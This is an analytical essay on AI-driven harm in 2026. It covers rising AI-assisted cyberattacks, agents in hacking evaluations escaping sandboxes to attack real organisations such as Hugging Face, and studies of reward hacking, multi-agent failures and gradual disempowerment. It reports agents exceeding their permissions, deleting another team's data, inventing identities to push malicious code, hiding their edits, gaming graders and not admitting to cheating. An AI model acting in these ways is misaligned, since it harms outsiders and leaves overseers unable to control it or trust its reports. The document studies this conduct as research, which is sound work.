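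The attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses and thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, but they were also noisy and so easier to detect. In the formula for expected harm, this means more attempts and probably a better chance of success against careless targets, but no new kind of damage.

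The NCSC had expected something like this, forecasting in an earlier assessment that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. A forecast deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards, but the NCSC didn't estimate the size of the increase, and its forecast would have been hard to get wrong.

Longer British records give reason not to read too much into any rise. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the number of attacks the NCSC classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025. AI agents were much worse at hacking then, so serious incidents can evidently double without much help from them. The rate then stayed at about four a week from October 2025 until the NCSC's annual conference in 2026, according to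 The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That period overlaps with the half-year in which the share of riskier accounts at Anthropic jumped, which suggests that AI users can become more worrying without immediately affecting the number of serious incidents.

Japan has the most striking numbers. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, it received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in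 October. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. These figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the full total is probably higher.

But one attack can lead to many reports. If a thief breaks into a cloud provider that stores data for 100 companies, the regulator may receive 100 reports. *Double Trouble* notes that such incidents are becoming more common, and in December, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported a surge in them. Some of the October reports may also concern older break-ins that companies found only after alarming news prompted them to check. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a fivefold rise in the daily rate, and an increase in attacks is the more likely explanation for much of it.

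The link to AI is weaker. Observers think attackers used AI in many of the Japanese cases, but the figures don't separate those cases from the rest.

The FBI warned on 5 December that criminals had been running AI-assisted campaigns against government, police and other critical organisations worldwide since at least October. It named no victims or culprits, Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but no exact number was given. In November, the FBI had issued an alert about a single tool, ARTEX, which attackers have used since at least August. In December, it described ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

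Some private security companies report so many incidents that they are turning clients away, and they cite AI as the cause, though not all of them agree (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). All these reports concern cyberattacks and data theft, so they don't show whether AI-assisted surveillance or weapons-making has grown too.

### Did better AI cause the rise?

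AI-assisted hacking probably grew in the autumn of 2026. The agencies and the regulator work separately, so they are unlikely to have all misread their records in the same direction at the same time. But they can't show that improvements in AI's capabilities caused the growth.

More people using AI would produce more AI-assisted attacks even if the models had stopped improving. Growth in users could explain part of the rise that officials see, but it alone wouldn't change the proportion of banned accounts that are dangerous, so it is a poor explanation for Guru and colleagues' result. The number of users also depends partly on capability, since people are more likely to use an AI that works.

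Cheaper and easier access is a more likely cause of the autumn rise than improved capability. Martin reports that the NCSC blames ready-made attack tools combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The timing is consistent with this, since ARTEX was in use by August, the rise the NCSC saw began in September, and the Japanese reports rose sharply in October. Models have been improving fast, but nobody has measured anything like a fivefold jump in capability in one month, whereas a free tool can spread among criminals in weeks.

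Still, ARTEX would be useless with a model that couldn't carry out an attack. Like the two skills in the earlier example, better models and easier access work together. It is partly a mistake to ask which one caused the rise, because removing either might have prevented it. The distinction matters more when deciding how to respond, since a government will go after resellers if it thinks the problem is access, but worry about the next model if it thinks the problem is capability.

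Every source also has interests that could bias its reports. Anthropic sells AI to security teams and gains if people believe that AI is powerful, that attackers already use it and that Anthropic catches them. But admitting that spies and thieves used its product also does it some harm, so its reports aren't simply advertising. Security agencies and companies may get more money when people are frightened, although the NCSC's main advice in November was to fix old weaknesses, which doesn't promote anything new. The Japanese companies have the least reason to exaggerate, since a breach embarrasses them and the law makes them report it, but they often don't know whether the thief used AI.

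Better data could separate these explanations. AI companies could publish the number of active accounts each month and have reviewers check a random sample for misuse, without knowing the date or the model. That would show whether misuse is growing faster than use. Companies could also follow the same users before and after a more capable model arrives at the same price. If those users attempt more harmful things or succeed more often, capability is a likely cause. If misuse rises after a price cut with no change in the model, the cause is access.

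On the victims' side, regulators could count each break-in once, however many companies it affects, and record both when it happened and when someone discovered it. Researchers could also keep a fixed set of decoy computers online, all with the same known flaws, and count the attacks each month. That count wouldn't depend on how alert real companies were or how many used the same supplier. Constantin reports that ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the labels it sends to a server, so the researchers could tell some of the AI-assisted attacks from the rest, at least until the attackers changed the labels.

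## Can an AI cause unintended harm while doing the task it was given?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into companies' computers while taking tests, though nobody involved wanted them to attack real companies. People had argued for years about whether an AI could do harm this way, and part of the argument began with a proposal to build tools instead of agents.

### Tools that turn into agents

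In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for overlooking a safer kind of AI, which he called *tool AI*. Such an AI works out an answer, shows it to a person and does nothing more. Google Maps, for example, calculates a route but doesn't drive the car, so a driver who knows that a bridge is closed can ignore the route. If tools could do everything people need, nobody would have to build agents.

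The writer Gwern Branwen replied that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. Having a person approve every step is slow, so companies that let an AI act on its own will beat companies that don't. Branwen also argued that acting makes an AI better at thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, try something and learn from the result. The argument about speed has held up well. Coding agents can now work for hours without anyone approving each command, which is much of their appeal.

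*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could suggest may be to turn the AI itself into an agent with that goal. The AI is one of the resources available for achieving the goal, and if it is very capable, it may be the best one. A commenter below the post objected that an AI told to do one limited thing and then stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on. The reply was that an AI told to suggest a plan and then stop can still suggest turning it into an agent.

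The reply holds only for an AI that knows enough about itself to include itself in its plans, which Google Maps does not. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more of an agent each time that seemed like a good idea. That gradual change is closer to what has happened. The finance director could reasonably start with an AI that lists the idle machines, move to one that prepares the commands for approval, and then to one that runs them.

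Karnofsky's idea of limiting an AI to recommendations still protects people who use it, because an AI that can only recommend deleting a database can't delete one. But the protection depends on someone reading each recommendation carefully, and people will probably read less carefully after hundreds of good ones.

### How a harmless goal leads to a harmful step

An agent can't finish a long task in one action, so it has to adopt sub-goals, which the person who set the task may never see.

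*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a store of software files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent can get from the goal of freeing up space to this result in four steps.

1. A person asks for more free space and doesn't mention the other teams, perhaps because it seems obvious that their work matters.
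2. The agent adopts the sub-goal of finding files to delete.
3. It compares the options by how much space they free. One huge file does the job faster than hundreds of small ones.
4. The loss to the other team doesn't count against deleting the huge file, because the goal is only about space. Unless the agent's training, its instructions or its permissions rule that option out, the agent takes it.

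The discussion under *Tools want to become agents* has a clearer example. A machine has two modules, each useful for one kind of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay. The owner hadn't told the machine that they would need that module the next day.

Harmful sub-goals become more likely when a task is hard. An agent that can finish a task within the rules may never look for another way. If the task is impossible within the rules, an agent that keeps trying can succeed only by doing something its user didn't allow. Some sub-goals also help with nearly every task. Passwords, computing power and wider access are useful both for fixing a website and for analysing sales, so agents given quite different goals may all try to get them.

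An agent can also stop and report that it is stuck. Whether it does so depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that agents had acted against real outsiders during tests of their hacking skill. These tasks were less harmless than freeing up disk space, since the agents had to attack something, but the intended targets were test software and simulated networks.

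OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. The agents got out of an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and looked for solutions on other organisations' computers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

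According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took full control of one server, obtained some private data and got passwords for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI describes the private data as limited and reports no effect on its own customers. Hugging Face still had to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened, which is expensive even when little data is taken.

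OpenAI had removed several safeguards to measure the models' most dangerous capabilities. The models refused fewer hacking requests than usual, and the filters that normally block such work were off. OpenAI also hadn't extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In a separate test, OpenAI added the software and instructions that surround the models in ChatGPT, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold.

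Most of the trouble involved the hardest tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. We would expect this if agents break rules mainly when they can't succeed within them.

Much of the attack was also pointless. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they had read that the test would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had got the flag, so days of hacking added nothing to their scores.

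### Anthropic's agents and three organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of a total of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but the testing company, Irregular, had left the internet connected because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

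In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, the model Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used passwords taken from that computer to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers'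 clocks showed the year 2026.

The sixth run used an unreleased research model. When the model couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the exercise.

The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

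Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate could be far higher among agents that find an open internet connection. Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model *could* have reached the internet, and most of its tests aren't connected to it.

### Ten test runs out of 122

AISI's agents had an open connection. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms the widely reported figure that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

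The agents had to take over simulated networks and retrieve a flag. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

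In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

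The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July because of unusual traffic.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 seems to account for the other nine runs. That would be nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with other models. The comparison is less reliable because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

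### Misaligned, insecure or badly instructed?

In July, Anthropic explained its three incidents mostly as a security problem. It judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had reason to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By the end of August, it had partly changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributes the incidents to poor security, but also to two alignment failures. One is motivated reasoning, as when Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that its victims were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

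AISI's report came out between the two statements and may have contributed to the change. In AISI's runs, nobody had told the agents they had no internet access. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were still in a fictional exercise, and its analysis so far is mixed.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they attacked them. The security failure also differed in each case. OpenAI's barrier turned out to be too weak, Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened one on purpose.

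The agents might have been following badly written instructions, an explanation that is most convincing for the runs at Irregular. Anthropic told its models to find a flag, set no limits on where to look and gave them false information about the internet. An OpenAI model made the same mistake in a test at Irregular, attacking a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Because models from two companies went wrong in the same way in the same tester's environment, the test was probably a large part of the problem.

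Obedience is a weaker explanation for what happened at AISI. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, but in other runs, agents did similar things even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* points out that agents taking a hacking test were doing what AISI had asked. But AISI never told them to deceive anyone, and the article also notes that Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's guide to how its models should behave, says they should almost never lie or deceive.

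The argument that instructions fully determined what the agents did is weaker still for Hugging Face, because the agents disagreed with each other. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if somebody with authority had approved. A few agents read the same message board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

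The best evidence for an alignment failure comes from an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks where models could get high marks by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In simulations partly based on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly. So rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to do much worse things to succeed at a task. The experiment doesn't prove that this caused any particular incident, but OpenAI found in its records that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training rewarded it.

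These explanations are compatible. The harm at Hugging Face probably required a model whose training had rewarded cheating, impossible tasks and a weak barrier. Removing any one of them might have prevented it.

These explanations differ more on whether the AI systems had goals of their own. If the agents were obeying bad instructions, they had only the goals they were given and the sub-goals needed to reach them. If the problem was security, their goals hardly matter, because a network that agents can't get through holds back obedient and scheming ones alike. If alignment failed, the agents may or may not have had goals of their own. An agent that misreads evidence because it is trying to finish its task is still pursuing a goal it was given. But if a model carried a drive for high marks from training into every later task, that would be a goal of its own. Anthropic's deliberately corrupted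 model comes close, since it even gave advice on making biological weapons in order to score well with whatever was grading its work.

Anthropic reports no sign that the models in its three incidents had goals of their own. The OpenAI agents are harder to classify. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently studied about 1,300 records of their work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board in one week and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they wrote down for joining was to learn how the test marked answers so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

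Tricking the marking system is a natural sub-goal for an agent trying to pass a test. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group, an aim no person had set. In the three incidents, this is the closest the agents came to having a goal of their own. However, they picked up this aim from one another during a single set of tests, and nobody has shown that they would pursue it elsewhere, so "sub-goal" seems the safer description for now.

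### Does this kind of harm rise with capability?

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect misalignment risk to rise with capability. First, more capable AI may be more likely to become seriously misaligned, to the point of strategically deceiving its developers, especially if it does more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Second, people will use it more and give it more access. Third, it will be better at causing problems, from quietly weakening a company's security to escaping the company's control.

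The first reason is about AI that works against its developers, so it mostly doesn't apply to an AI with no goals of its own. The other two apply to any agent that can pick a harmful sub-goal. An agent with more access can damage more things, and a more skilled agent is more likely to make a harmful plan work.

Redwood Research's rough guess is that if an AI made AI research three times as fast and its developer did nothing special about misalignment, the risk would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The guess rises to 5% for research ten times as fast, and to 25% for an AI that could just about do all the research itself. These numbers are about AI seizing power, so they don't apply to unintended harm such as deleted files. But the risk rises steeply because several factors increase at once and their effects multiply, and that is true of unintended harm too.

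AISI's incident shows how access and skill combine. AISI had judged internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The permission stayed the same while the agent became able to do much more with it. Models have become more skilled since then. On a test of complete attacks, including recovery from mistakes, Irregular found average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

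Better agents don't necessarily choose harmful steps more often. Test results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026 suggest the opposite. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the marking, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as in the case of the deleted file. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports a figure of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

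GPT-6.2 Astra also took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The model least likely to cheat was therefore one of the best at hacking ever tested, which is evidence against the idea that harmful shortcuts come automatically with skill. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more.

AISI reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year, when it measured how often models tried to cheat in its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model did so at least sometimes, with no clear trend as capability rose. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These are probably underestimates, because AISI's AI monitor may have missed some attempts. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to cheating.

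Anthropic's three incidents are also mildly encouraging. The oldest model involved carried on after recognising that its victim was real, and only the newest stopped. But the three models were in different situations, and Anthropic itself is wary of reading much into the comparison.

Good behaviour in Gray Swan's tests may not carry over to harder conditions. The tests use ordinary tasks, while the incidents happened on very difficult tasks with safeguards removed. Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents small-scale cheating as a warning about settings where more is at stake. That is plausible, but it is less certain that a model that doesn't cheat on easy tasks won't cheat on harder ones, because it may not have needed to cheat on the easy ones.

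OpenAI reports that its models' cheating has also become more complex as the models have improved, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that several other sources have seen the same. AISI warns that the consequences could therefore grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant.

### Fewer bad actions, more harm

The harm can grow even if the rate of harmful shortcuts falls a long way. In the earlier example, an agent made half as many mistakes per task but had more accidents. That example left out the size of each accident, which can also grow. Suppose a company replaces an agent that takes a harmful shortcut in 62.8% of its tasks with one that does so in 0.8%. Both rates come from Gray Swan's tests, and the other numbers are invented.

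| Situation | Tasks a year | Share with a harmful shortcut | Average damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 62.8% | €10 | €6,280 |
| New agent, same work | 1,000 | 0.8% | €10 | €80 |
| New agent, ten times the work | 10,000 | 0.8% | €10 | €800 |
| New agent, ten times the work and wider access | 10,000 | 0.8% | €100 | €8,000 |

The new agent takes harmful shortcuts about 78 times less often. But the company gives it ten times as many tasks, and each shortcut does ten times as much damage because the agent can now change live systems. Together these two increases are a factor of 100, which is larger than the 78-fold reduction, so total damage rises slightly.

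Damage per task still falls from €6.28 to €0.80, so the company may be right to switch. But outsiders, such as the other users of a shared system, bear some of the damage and get none of the benefit.

As an agent's shortcuts become rarer, the average damage from each one also rises. People don't leave an agent alone with live systems if it misbehaves in most of its tasks. When it misbehaves in only 0.8% of them, people stop checking, and the remaining mistakes take longer to find. If people kept checking as carefully as before, the average damage would rise much less.

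Nobody seems to have published the numbers needed to tell whether total harm is rising. Agents do misbehave outside hacking tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI model sorted the complaints and rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 cases) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a task that went smoothly.

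The project's essay of the same name argues that losses have been small, with the worst in the thousands of dollars, only because people still give agents small jobs. It cites a forecast that 40% of business applications will include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier. If that is roughly right, the number of tasks is growing very fast, and complaints would multiply even if agents were becoming much better behaved. AI companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, how many go wrong, and what the damage costs before anyone could separate the effect of more tasks from a change in agents' behavior.

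## Can harm grow when nobody misuses AI and nothing malfunctions?

AI can cause harm without any misuse or malfunction to count as an incident. If every company in a town replaces its junior bookkeepers with agents that never make a mistake, many bookkeepers will be out of work. This is systemic harm, the Y in the formula for expected harm. Grey and Segerie point out that so many people and systems share responsibility for it that the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work well.

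### Causes further back

Most discussions of AI's dangers focus on misuse or malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, when the causes may lie much further back. According to one well-known account, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War. Their timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The trains ran as they should and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, so the case is an illustration of the idea rather than strong evidence for it.

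One way to recognise such a *structural* cause is to ask whether the risk would change if one person had behaved differently. A bombing usually wouldn't happen without the bomber, but a structural risk would stay much the same, because anyone else in that position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

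Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country having some weapons that would survive an attack, so that it could fire back. If AI became very good at tracking submarines and missiles, a government that didn't want war might fear losing its weapons and strike first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war without launching any weapons itself. They leave open how plausible this is.

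Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. The engineers feared that braking too often would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. This doesn't excuse the engineers, but others under the same pressure might well have made the same choice.

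### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. People can influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people get more of their influence from the fact that these institutions can't function without them.

Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because some company needs their work. Wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Governments need taxes, which gives them a reason to want productive citizens and schools to educate them. Even in South Korea and Taiwan, which were once dictatorships, the need for educated workers helped bring about democracy. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and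 whose families are among the people they might be told to shoot at.

Each job that AI takes over weakens one of these ties. Competition pushes companies to turn AI tools into agents and to do without human reviewers, and governments face similar pressure from other governments. People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants them to.

*Rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, give some idea of the result. A government that hardly taxes its citizens needs them less, and it can use that income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

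Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would move the problem elsewhere. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them, and they would be comfortable only as long as it chose to keep paying.

In the milder version, people get richer while their influence shrinks. In the extreme version, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out. The extreme version is much more speculative, because governments would have to let it continue long after the damage was obvious.

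Harm can grow even if no AI has goals of its own. One system may process tax returns, another guard a border and a third write advertisements, each doing exactly what its user asks. More obedient AI wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because people would have even more reason to hand over the work.

### Breadth and the last human jobs

The systemic harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on AI doing both people's current jobs and the ones they would otherwise move to, and most of the skills involved look harmless. If AI could only keep accounts, that would be hard on bookkeepers, but they could move to other work and governments would still need their taxes. An AI that could only design viruses might kill millions of people, but it wouldn't make teachers or soldiers any less necessary.

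People's influence may hold up as AI gains many new skills, then drop sharply when it gains one more. Suppose a port needs ten kinds of work and AI learns nine of them. The people who do the tenth can still close the port by striking, and they may earn more than ever because everything else has become so cheap. Once AI learns the tenth, they lose their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model with this pattern, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks but collapse before it has taken over all of them.

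The port has already changed before the last capability arrives, even though, as with the attacker who lacked one skill, that capability seems to do all the damage. Only one of the ten groups of workers can still close the port, and the other nine depend on that group's goodwill. A society could reach a similar position while average wages were still rising.

### Taking power with fewer helpers

In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union and failed, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI could give it secret loyalties, and a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

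A coup carried out with military robots would be misuse, because somebody would order it, but the years of automation that made it possible need not involve any misuse. A government might buy each robot simply to keep its soldiers out of danger, and a president might discover only later that nobody was left who could refuse an order to seize power.

The plotters need an AI that does what it is told, like the one in the paperclip story. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but that helps only if the plotters don't control the training. Davidson and colleagues are mostly concerned with AI more capable than today's, because present systems can't replace an army.

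### Agents that work for different people

Researchers can test on a small scale whether sensible behaviour by each agent produces a sensible result for all, by giving several agents a shared problem. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, did this in four simulated settings where several users wanted a share of something limited: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's appointments, or a group order or booking. Either one agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

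| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

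The clinic figures are for cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. Paliskara and colleagues tested 77 scenarios in total and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement.

With the computing budget, much of the trouble was that no agent decided whose work mattered most. Among agents using Sonnet 5, 66% acted at least once in groups of four, compared with only 10% in groups of 16. The large and small groups had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop, but adding an agent to lead the others improved results at every size.

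The experiment isn't a pure case of harm without malfunction, because some of the agents' behaviour would count as malfunction by any ordinary definition. In the group orders, at least one agent acted against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, according to the AI that judged them.

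The closest example of harm without misuse or malfunction is Opus 5 with the computing budget. Its agents never cancelled or cut back another user's work without consent, yet they achieved less than half of what a single agent did. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families interfered with other users' work between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so respecting each user's work didn't produce a good result for the group.

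Agents can also do badly as a group because they reason in similar ways. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 on average. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, the average fell to 5.12, and when each saw a different number, it rose to 7.25. Agents chose the most popular option about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers seem to have helped by stopping whole groups from making the same choice at once. Thousands of companies that rely on the same model could have a similar problem, even if its advice to each were reasonable.

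### When safety is nobody's job

A shared goal doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, because catching just enough cases and treating nobody else would still have cost $1,445 per patient. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

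Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent across five Claude models and found no clear trend overall in how the gap between them changed with capability. In a sepsis detection task, the gap was larger for the more capable models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about five for the two least capable. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

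Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each person in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught a share of cases about 24 points higher. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference was about four points and no longer statistically significant. In the news task, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

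Statistics of this kind can't prove what caused the gap, but changing the teams gives better evidence. Group chats, mutual reviews, and telling every agent it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. The study covers only Claude models, and an AI judged how the agents had behaved.

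### Losing the skill to step in

The agents' remedy was to put someone in charge who would notice trouble. In a company, that would often be a human, who has to know the work well enough to notice it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. At four Polish centres, the study followed 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations done without AI. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe it as about 6%.

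The patients weren't randomly assigned, and those examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled.

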